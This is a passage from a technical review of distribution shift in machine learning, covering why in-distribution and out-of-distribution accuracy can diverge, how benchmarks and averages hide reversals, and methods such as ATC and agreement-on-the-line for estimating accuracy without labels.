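The similarity term compares the copies' gradients, which measure how much each copy's output changes when a feature changes. The resulting 24,000 models made it much easier to see that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

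Earlier studies could easily have missed this. Suppose two networks start from different seeds, and a researcher tests each after two and after ten passes:

| Network | Passes | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 92% | 80% |
| A | 10 | 94% | 74% |
| B | 2 | 92% | 70% |
| B | 10 | 94% | 64% |

In both networks, OOD accuracy falls six points as ID accuracy rises two. A researcher who keeps only the fully trained versions sees two models with 94% ID accuracy and different OOD accuracies, and concludes that ID and OOD accuracy are unrelated. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and pooled all ten networks, the falling pattern in their own results became a vertical line of points. The common practice of keeping the version with the best ID accuracy also hides the pattern, and it discards the versions that would have worked better at the new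 hospital.

Teney and colleagues then trained models on five other datasets with standard methods and found inverse patterns of varying strength on four. One was Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Another involves sorting research papers by subject as the papers change over the years. On both, ID and OOD accuracy peaked at different stages of training. They also point to little-noticed results in earlier papers, including a subset of CIFAR-10-style images on which classifiers with higher ID accuracy do worse.

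These experiments show that a reversal can occur with ordinary training on datasets that researchers already use, but not that reversals are common. Waterbirds was designed to test reliance on backgrounds, and Miller and colleagues found that networks stayed on a rising line throughout training on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. Teney and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the shift, expecting mild shifts to give rising lines and severe ones to give trade-offs. To use this explanation, a developer would still need a way to tell beforehand whether a shift will be mild or severe.

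### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one set of conditions that can turn the slope negative. The main conditions are wrong labels in the training data and nuisance features, which are unrelated to the right answer.

They tested this on a version of a satellite image dataset in which the region of the world partly predicts what an image shows. They corrupted each label with 50% probability and fine-tuned more than 400 networks in various configurations. The results depended on whether a network had memorised its training data, meaning it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

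| Training labels | Memorised? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Yes | Negative |
| Half corrupted | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

An experiment with coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result. The network had to decide whether a digit was below five, and colour was a misleading clue. The correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and became negative when many were. In both experiments, wrong labels reversed the correlation only when the misleading clue was also present.

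Memorising wrong labels has this effect because the sound features cannot help with it. If someone has labelled a picture of an airport "stadium", the network cannot reproduce that label by recognising the airport, so it has to use some incidental detail in the picture. Such details do little harm on similar data, but they can mislead the network when the data change.

The paper's theorem concerns a linear classifier that answers "positive" if its weighted sum, or score, is above zero. Some features determine the right answer exactly, and the rest are nuisance features. The shift changes only the nuisance features, each by an independent random amount. The theorem then has three conditions:

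1. The classifier gives real weight to the nuisance features it uses. Each such weight has a size of at least τ and at most M.
2. The shift pushes these features against their weights, by an average of at least γ. The average counts features with larger weights more heavily.
3. The classifier's positive scores are small. If it uses k nuisance features, no positive score exceeds τγk.

If all three hold, every input that the classifier had labelled positive gets a negative label after the shift with a probability of at least

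1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

C is the highest positive score and σ describes how much the shift varies at random.

For example, a classifier might give a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 nuisance features and never produce a score above 2. Suppose a shift moves each feature by an average of 0.5 against its weight, with σ equal to 1. The score then falls by an average of 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5, enough to turn a score of 2 negative. Γ is 4.5, so at least 98.9% of the positive answers change. With 50 nuisance features, the score falls by 2.5 on average, and the theorem guarantees only that at least 22% of the positive answers change. With 20, the score falls by only 1 on average, so the third condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee.

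More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. If the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them, and a classifier needs more nuisance features to memorise them all. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. As they added data, ID accuracy rose but OOD accuracy fell. When all the labels were correct, both accuracies rose.

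The theorem sets a minimum for the error after a shift but does not prove that the slope is negative; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. In the simulation with wrong labels, the reversal was strongest when the shift pointed directly against the classifier's weights, and the relation became positive again as the angle between them approached 90 degrees. This fits the Gaussian model of accuracy on the line, in which the shift has a random direction.

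The experiment demonstrates a possible cause but doesn't show how often it operates, since few developers would knowingly train on satellite images with half the labels corrupted. It also doesn't establish whether wrong labels cause the reversals on Camelyon17. Stopping training early may be a useful precaution, because networks that stopped before they had memorised the wrong labels kept a positive relation.

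### What a benchmark has to contain

So far the reversals look like exceptions to a rule that holds on most benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the benchmarks make the rule look more general than it is. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether models avoid shortcuts.
2. A test set can reveal reliance on a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the right answer changes enough. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the change as either a reversal of the link or a large enough loss of its strength relative to noise.
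3. When the link does change enough, accuracy on the line disappears, because models gain ID accuracy from a shortcut that costs them OOD accuracy.
4. Most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line.

Most leading benchmarks therefore do not contain the harmful change, so a high OOD score on them is not evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

The earlier scanner-mark example shows what "enough" means. At the hospital where the mark was right for 92% of patients, the model that used it still did better than the one that used the lung, so the two models lie on a rising line. The link between mark and disease is weaker at both hospitals than in the training data, but only testing at the hospital where the mark was right for 60% of patients would reveal the problem.

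The second premise seems hard to dispute, and the argument explains how shortcuts can be widespread even when models with higher accuracy on the original data also have higher accuracy on the shifted data. But the argument concerns what benchmarks can test and doesn't settle how well models will perform in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the research for a general audience, describes the benchmarks with accuracy on the line as an ideal setting, in which a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well. If most real deployments resemble this setting, the benchmarks represent them fairly, even though they are useless for finding shortcuts. Nobody can estimate the share of such deployments from a collection of benchmarks that researchers assembled for other reasons.

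The absence of a linear relation does not prove that models use a shortcut, since near-identical test images can also obscure one. If researchers follow the recommendation to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, future studies will report fewer linear relations partly because of that choice. To find better tests, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can change the link between a feature and the right answer. Stanford HAI advises developers against averaging results over several datasets, because an average can hide large differences between them.

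### Averages within one dataset

An average over a single test set can also hide a reversal. Suppose a new hospital's test set has 700 ordinary images and 300 unusual ones, and a developer replaces an old model with one that has higher ID accuracy.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 700 ordinary images | 75% (525 right) | 90% (630 right) |
| 300 unusual images | 60% (180 right) | 45% (135 right) |
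| All 1,000 images | 70.5% (705 right) | 76.5% (765 right) |

The overall score rises by 6 points, while accuracy on the 300 unusual images falls by 15. If many models follow this pattern, a plot of their overall accuracies slopes upward even though a plot for the unusual images alone would slope downward.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such groups in existing benchmarks. Most earlier tools for finding groups on which a model fails need labels for attributes such as age or camera type. Their method, OODSelect, needs only the models' right and wrong answers:

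1. Train many models on the ID data, and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD images each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose how many images, S, the group should contain.
4. Give every OOD image a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

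The first part favours images on which models with better ID accuracy do worse. The second part keeps the group at the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly. The method changes only which images count towards the OOD score, not the models or their ID accuracies.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the OOD images from a fifth, gathered by a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 OOD images, but −0.60 over a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

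For each test set, the next table shows the largest group the search found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's detailed appendix, which gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for the X-rays. The discrepancy matters little, because the appendix also reports a correlation of −0.83 for a group of 50,000 X-rays.

| OOD test set | Correlation, full set | Size of selected group | Correlation, group | Rank correlation, group |
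|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
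| Sketches of objects and animals | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The groups vary greatly in size, and the one for the sketches is so small that its result may mean little. For the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few extreme models probably account for the negative value. The results for X-rays and online comments are much more reliable.

Better models can do worse on the selected 77% of the X-rays and still do better overall, but only if accuracy on the remaining 23% rises more than three times as steeply as it falls on the 77%. For example, a loss of 2 points on the larger part and a gain of 20 on the smaller part add up to an overall gain of about 3 points. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together but not how far they move, so the loss for this large group of patients could be small. A developer would need the accuracy for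 each group to know whether the loss matters.

### Could the search have created the reversal?

A search through 71,433 images for a group with a negative correlation may find one by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore split their models at random, using 60% to select the images, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations they report. A negative correlation peculiar to the models used for selection should not appear in the final 20%.

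Random division can still put similar networks on both sides, such as a larger and a smaller version of the same network. When the team instead split the networks by family, for example with ResNets on one side and vision transformers on the other, the X-ray correlations changed in strength but supported the same conclusion. Results for random groups of images were also as expected. For example, random groups of 5,000 or more X-rays had correlations of about 0.85, close to the value for the full set.

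Another possible explanation is that a search might simply collect hard images, which every model gets wrong. The paper describes the correlation for the most frequently misclassified images as close to zero. This is true for most of the test sets, but on the X-rays the 5,000 hardest images had a correlation of −0.40. The 5,000 X-rays chosen by OODSelect had a correlation of −0.98, so difficulty could explain part of the effect there but not most of it.

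These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result. They also count against the skill-and-difficulty explanation of the linear relation, in which more skill helps on every image, so no group could have a reliably negative correlation. The models must differ in which features they use as well as in overall skill.

But the controls used new models on the same images, so they don't show that the next 10,000 patients at that institution would include a similar group, or how to recognise its members. A stronger test would be to train a program to recognise the selected images, apply it to new ones, and check whether the correlation is also negative among those it picks out.

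It is also uncertain whether shortcuts cause the reversal. The X-ray collections differ in their annotation guidelines, so the OOD institution may have labelled some borderline images differently from the training sources. A model that learned the training sources' conventions better would then score lower on these images, even if it used no shortcut. The control for difficulty accounts for this only partly, because borderline images are not necessarily the ones most models get wrong.

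Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found differences between the selected X-rays and the full set. A category of conditions affecting the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, accounted for 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. The proportions of patients by sex, race and use of support devices such as tubes also differed. The share of images without any abnormality was almost the same in both, at 39% and 38%, so label shift is not the reason. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded pictures tended to show bobcats centred and in daylight. These differences suggest possible shortcuts, but no experiment changed one of these features to see whether the models' answers changed. The team also asked language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions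 were inconsistent.

In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging. In the conference proceedings, they write only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

A hospital could not use even a reliable group as a warning before deployment, because finding one takes labelled images from the new setting and a large collection of trained models. The result also applies to models trained on the same ID data. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected images without further training, the correlations were positive again, from 0.62 for everyday objects to 0.94 for X-rays and 1.00 for tissue slides. They caution against taking this as a sign of robustness, because the models' training data may have included both the ID and the selected images, or neither.

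## Estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels

Before a hospital starts to use a model, it usually has plenty of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses to check the model's answers against. A reliable way to estimate accuracy from these unlabelled scans would do much of what a failure law does for a bridge designer who knows the expected traffic and wants to predict how long a weld will last.

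The hospital could also label some of the scans. If a model is right about 80% of the time, 400 randomly chosen scans with correct labels give an estimate within 4 percentage points of its true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever the kind of shift. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore most useful when even a few hundred labels can't be obtained, for instance because the right diagnosis emerges only months later or because conditions change faster than anyone can label the scans.

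### Identical inputs, different right answers

The program described earlier, which classifies flats by rent, will give the same answers for the same list of flats in ten years as it does today, but many of them will then be wrong because rents will have risen. Any estimate of accuracy computed only from the inputs and answers will be the same both times, so it must be wrong at least once.

Ruling out such changes in the relation between inputs and labels doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the flu program from the first section answers "flu" exactly when a patient has a fever. In winter, half the patients have flu, and a fever occurs in 95% of them and in 30% of the others. In summer, the share of patients with a fever falls from 62.5% to 33.25%. At least two explanations fit:

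- Flu has become rare (label shift). If one patient in twenty has flu, and fever is as common as before within each group, exactly 33.25% of patients have a fever. The program's accuracy is then 71%.
- Fewer people with a fever come to the clinic, but a fever means what it meant in winter (covariate shift). Then 76% of the patients with a fever have flu, 93% of those without one don't, and the program's accuracy is 88%.

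Taking the temperature of another million patients would not help the clinic decide between them.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this example with bell curves and proves a general result. Suppose we know the training distribution and the distribution of the new inputs exactly. We can determine the accuracy of every classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible relation p(y | x) between new inputs and labels. If two relations remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and we can't tell from the unlabelled data which relation holds. Anyone who knows the relation also knows the best possible classifier for the new setting, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

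Some assumptions about the shift make the estimate possible. Under covariate shift, an engineer can weight each error on labelled ID data by how much more common its input has become, p_new(x)/p_old(x). Under label shift, the weight is p_new(y)/p_old(y). In the flu example, the label-shift weight is 0.1 for patients with flu and 1.9 for the others, which gives the 71%. The covariate-shift calculation also requires every kind of new input to have occurred in the old data, which is not the case for many of the conditions that worry engineers.

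*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the same limit applies to classifiers that return a set of possible answers. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution, but they can't show which of the compatible relationships between inputs and labels produced the data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two features in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data shows which feature to trust, because the possible new settings differ only in their labels. Every estimator therefore relies on a stated or unstated assumption about the shift.

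### Confidence thresholding

A classifier typically assigns a probability to each class, and the largest of these is its confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs. This works if the answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but networks seldom keep this property when the data change. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to count inputs:

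1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled ID data kept out of training.
2. Find the threshold t for which the share of ID inputs with confidence below t equals that error rate.
3. Apply the same t to the new inputs. The share below it is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 ID images wrong, and exactly 100 of its answers on those images have a confidence below 0.62. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 240 of 1,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 76%. The 100 least confident answers need not be the wrong ones, since only the totals have to match. The method can also measure confidence by negative entropy instead of the largest probability. Negative entropy is the sum of p × ln p over all classes, and it is highest when nearly all the probability is on one class.

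Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted images, rebuilt test sets and several real-world shifts, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC assumes that the threshold chosen on the original data still gives the right accuracy estimate on the new data. Some threshold would give the right estimate, but it may differ from the original one, and the evidence that the original one often works is only experimental.

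The assumption can fail when a model relies on a shortcut, such as the scanner mark in the earlier example. The model can be just as confident at a hospital where the mark is misleading, so it makes more errors while the number of low-confidence answers stays the same.

### Agreement on the line

Another quantity that requires no labels is how often two networks give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. Where ID and OOD accuracy lay close to a line on the probit scale, the agreement of pairs of networks lay close to a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Where the accuracies scattered, so did the agreements. An engineer can therefore estimate the accuracy line without labels from the new setting:

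1. Take several networks trained for the same task and measure the accuracy of each on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair, measure the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, once on ID data and once on the new data.
3. Fit a line to these pairs: Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.
4. Check the fit. Baek and colleagues call an R² of at least 0.95 strong and one of 0.75 or less weak. With a weak fit, the estimate is not trustworthy.
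5. Put each network's ID accuracy into the same formula: Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the old inputs and 76% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 85%. On probit axes, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.45. A network with 92% accuracy on the old inputs should then have about 79% accuracy on the new ones.

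A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement. Subtracting the agreement line from the accuracy line removes the intercept and leaves, for every pair,

average Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × (average Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement))

With three or more networks, there are enough of these equations to solve for each network's OOD accuracy. If two networks each have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 88% of ID inputs and 74% of OOD inputs, the simple version estimates that both have 76% OOD accuracy. The refined version estimates 77%, because their OOD agreement is higher than the 73% the line predicts.

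The table compares the two lines and gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Shift | Accuracy line, slope (R²) | Agreement line, slope (R²) | Error, ALine-D | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set (10.1) | 0.84 (0.999) | 0.86 (0.997) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, another rebuilt set (10.2) | 0.77 (0.999) | 0.84 (0.996) | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial fog | 0.83 (0.995) | 0.87 (0.996) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
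| CIFAR-10, artificial snow | 0.76 (0.974) | 0.77 (0.974) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 (0.997) | 0.97 (0.993) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.95 (0.998) | 0.95 (0.995) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.70 (0.738) | 0.41 (0.424) | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.37 (0.263) | 0.38 (0.226) | 5.5 | 11.9 |

On most of the shifts with a clean line, ATC and ALine-D each have an average error of about two points or less. This is roughly as precise as estimating accuracy from 400 labels, which would give an average error of about 1.6 points for a model that is right 80% of the time. ATC does worst on weak models, whereas ALine-D works about equally well for weak and strong ones. On the wildlife and tissue images, the agreements scatter, which is the check's warning sign, and the errors are larger. ALine-D still beats ATC there by a wide margin, but on the wildlife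 images the plain average of the confidences does slightly better than either, with an error of 4.5 points.

On the other rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, the estimates are off by nearly four points even though the agreements pass the check. The agreements lie almost perfectly on a line, but that line is steeper than the accuracy line. A high R² can't detect this difference because it measures only how closely the agreements follow their own line.

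A developer with a single network can apply the method to copies saved at different stages of its training. On the rebuilt test sets, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 points for one trained on ImageNet. The method does not work for nearest-neighbour classifiers or random forests. Under artificial fog, their accuracies lie on the same line as those of networks, but their agreement line has a different slope and intercept, for reasons Baek and colleagues leave open.

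### Fine-tuned models that agree too much

The method requires networks that make different mistakes. Developers now often fine-tune copies of one pretrained model briefly, and these copies may make much the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways to vary the copies: starting the last layer (the head) from random values, changing the order of the training examples, and training on different random subsets of them.

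Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. The table gives ALine-D's errors relative to the true score, so a 10% error on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points. The image models are classifiers trained on top of a CLIP model. The others are small language models that answer questions or decide how two sentences relate.

| Source of variety | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
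|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of examples | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subsets of examples | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

When the models were trained on data in a different order or on different subsets, their agreements on images still lay close to a line, but the line was near the diagonal, where agreement is as high on the new data as on the old. The estimated loss of accuracy is therefore almost zero. An engineer who relied on the R² check would see a good fit and trust an accuracy estimate that is much too high.

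The study also combined models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. After fine-tuning for the same language task, they all lay on one accuracy line, and the agreement between them followed the same line. Image models with different pretraining data did not share a single accuracy line. With random heads and several base models, ALine-D had errors between 0.6% and 6.3% on six language shifts. On images, its errors ranged from 2% on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set to 18% on a set of household objects in different visual styles, where ATC had errors of 28% to 84%. On ImageNet-V2, however, ATC was more accurate, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D.

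These figures exclude shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, such as the wildlife and tissue images. This is fair to the extent that a user could exclude them in the same way, but the method therefore gives no trustworthy estimate for some of the shifts that matter most. The method was also unreliable for pretrained models used zero-shot, and the study did not cover long written answers.

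### Networks that are wrong together

Networks can also make similar errors even when they start from different random values. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained six networks on 1,200 points of the function sin(x² + y²) at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and tested them at distances between 2.2 and 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, but the networks' error was above 4, so answering zero every time would have been more accurate. The networks differed from each other by only about a quarter of this error.

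On a second function, which falls with the square of the distance, the error at new distances was 2.42, and the disagreement between networks was only 9% of that. These networks consist of piecewise-linear units, so their predictions continue in straight lines beyond the training data, and here they all continued in the same direction.

The experiment shows that independently trained networks can share an error because they share a design, and unlabelled data alone could not have exposed that error. It doesn't refute agreement on the line, because both tasks are toy problems in which a network predicts a number rather than a class, and the method uses the change in agreement between old and new data rather than the raw level of agreement.

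### Ten methods on 29 datasets

Researchers had mostly tested such estimators on corrupted versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, which is 1 if the method orders the models correctly and −1 if it reverses the order. They call a method effective if this correlation is above 0.7. The correlation measures only whether a method can choose among models, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1.

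The table shows the results of the four best methods on 16 of the datasets, and how many of the ten methods were effective. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer after small changes to an image. COTT compares a model's predicted labels on the new data with the true labels in the old data.

| New data | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods |
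|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet, severely corrupted | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| Small ImageNet, severely corrupted | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 4 |
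| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Six visual styles (DomainNet) | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Images selected as hard (ImageNet-A) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Wildlife, new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wildlife, new cameras (TerraInc) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
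| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Photographs of blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. This is true of the typical method, but the best ones do better. Agreement passes 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and ATC on 19, and most of these are natural shifts. However, the failures include wildlife cameras, a new hospital and groups of patients, which are close to the cases an engineer would care about. Neighbourhood invariance also became less effective as corruptions grew more severe, which is when accuracy falls most.

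The good results on new backgrounds are consistent with the impossibility argument. Yu and colleagues suggest that this dataset mainly involves covariate shift, with little change in the relation between images and labels, so the models' behaviour on the new inputs provides most of the information needed to estimate accuracy.

The last three rows are groups in which a spurious correlation misleads models. In the CelebA training data, for example, blond hair is correlated with being female, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models therefore confidently classify blond men as not blond. On the X-rays, agreement is negatively correlated with accuracy, so a hospital that used agreement to choose a model would tend to pick one that misses more of the ill women.

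Yu and colleagues tested whether small groups are a problem in themselves by applying five methods to single categories of another dataset, one without a strong spurious correlation. The methods worked about as well as usual, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports the view that spurious correlations cause the failure. COTT's failure may have a simpler explanation, because each of the three groups contains only one class. A model that classifies every waterbird correctly predicts a single label for the whole group. This is very different from the mixture of labels in the old data, and COTT gives lower accuracy estimates when the two differ. The control did not include COTT, so it can't separate the two explanations.

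### Predicting failure from inside the model

These methods all use a model's outputs or its last layers. A network is more likely to be right on a new input if it reaches its answer in the usual way, so its internal computation may reveal likely errors that its confidence does not. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on individual answers from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

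One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. Researchers had already located internal states that carry the intermediate results of this comparison. The method, called counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new question and record the internal state that should carry the intermediate result.
2. Run it on old questions that it answers correctly, but replace the corresponding state with the recorded one.
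3. Check how often the output changes to the answer that the transplanted state should produce. If it usually does, the model probably processed the new question in its normal way, and its answer to that question is probably right.

When the questions gave prices in lira instead of dollars, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's confidence. It was the best method in eight of ten cases, which covered five tasks with two changes each, such as added typing errors or another language.

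The method requires someone to know how the model solves the task. For multiple-choice exam questions on mixed subjects, where researchers know little beyond the format, it was no better than confidence on familiar data. None of the changes altered the rule for the right answer, so the experiments did not test the kind of shift that makes estimation impossible. An AUC measures how well a method ranks answers, so estimating an error rate in a new setting from that ranking would take a further step.

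*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) looks for warning signs that need no data from the new setting. The images of one class form a cloud of points in a network's second-to-last layer, and the paper uses two measures to describe these clouds. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads. Utility is low when the network has compressed the cloud more than is needed to separate the classes. The team trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained a new last layer to recognise classes from other datasets. Networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy differed widely on the new classes, and those with lower dimension and utility tended to do worse.

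They then examined 20 image architectures, each with an older and a newer set of published parameters. The newer sets are more accurate on ImageNet. For the 14 architectures in their table of clear predictions, the two measures correctly predicted which set would do better on nine other datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). ImageNet accuracy correctly predicted the better set in only 37% of cases, though that figure seems to cover all 20 architectures.

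This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the measures favoured the older parameters for 13 of the 14 architectures. The same table implies that always choosing the older parameters would have been right in 67% of the comparisons. For the most accurate architecture in the table, a large vision transformer, the measures were right on only one of nine datasets. The measures are also not very informative about a model that keeps its original task in worse conditions. On corrupted images with the original classes, ID accuracy was the best predictor.

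## Measuring the size of a shift

A measure of a shift's severity would need to be available before deployment, and accuracy would need to fall in a similar way for different networks as the measure rises. Stress on a bridge weld has comparable properties, since a designer can compute it before the bridge is built and more stress reliably shortens the weld's life. Four quantities might serve for neural networks: the statistical distance between old and new data, the strength of an artificial corruption, the time since training, and how rare the things the network now encounters were in its training data.

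### Statistical distance

Take any set A of possible inputs, such as all pictures taken at night, and compare its share of the old data with its share of the new data. The total variation distance d is the largest difference that any choice of A can produce:

d = max over A of |P_old(A) − P_new(A)|

The distance d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the right answer for each input stays the same, ID and OOD accuracy differ by at most d, which is the bound mentioned earlier. Let A be the set of inputs that a network gets wrong. The network's error rates on the old and new data are P_old(A) and P_new(A), which differ by at most d because no set's probability differs by more than d between the two distributions.

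At a distance of 0.4, a network with 90% ID accuracy can have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%. Suppose night photographs replace 40% of a collection of daytime photographs. If the network was right about all the photographs they replaced and is wrong about all the new ones, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the replaced photographs included all its errors and it is right about all the new ones, its accuracy rises to 100%. The distance is the same in both cases because it depends only on the data.

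The distance can also be large when nothing relevant has changed. If a new camera prints a tiny date in the corner of every picture, the old and new pictures do not overlap, so d is 1 and the bound permits any accuracy. With real X-rays, Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9% of the time, so the distance between them is nearly 1.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) points out that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a limited sample. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that it takes no account of which models are in use. Theorists therefore introduced the HΔH-divergence, which starts from a family H of models. For two members of the family, one compares how often they disagree on old data with how often they disagree on new data. The divergence is the largest change in disagreement for any pair.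 For any model h in the family,

OOD error of h ≤ ID error of h + divergence + λ

where λ is the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that any single model in the family achieves. To see why, call that best model h*. On new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on old data is at most the sum of their ID errors, and on new data it can be larger by at most the divergence.

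Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled samples, but λ depends on the correct labels in the new setting. The divergence also grows with the variety of models in H, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that in the limiting case it becomes total variation again. Large neural networks form such a varied family that some network in it will respond to the date in the corner of the picture, so this irrelevant change again counts towards the divergence.

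According to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), these bounds are still loose because they are computed for the worst pair of models, and fixing one of the pair as the network in use gives a tighter bound. Agreement on the line also compares disagreement on old and new data, but it uses networks that have been trained. Its estimates have no guarantee, but they are often within two points of the true accuracy, while the range a bound guarantees may be 50 points wide.

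### Levels of corruption

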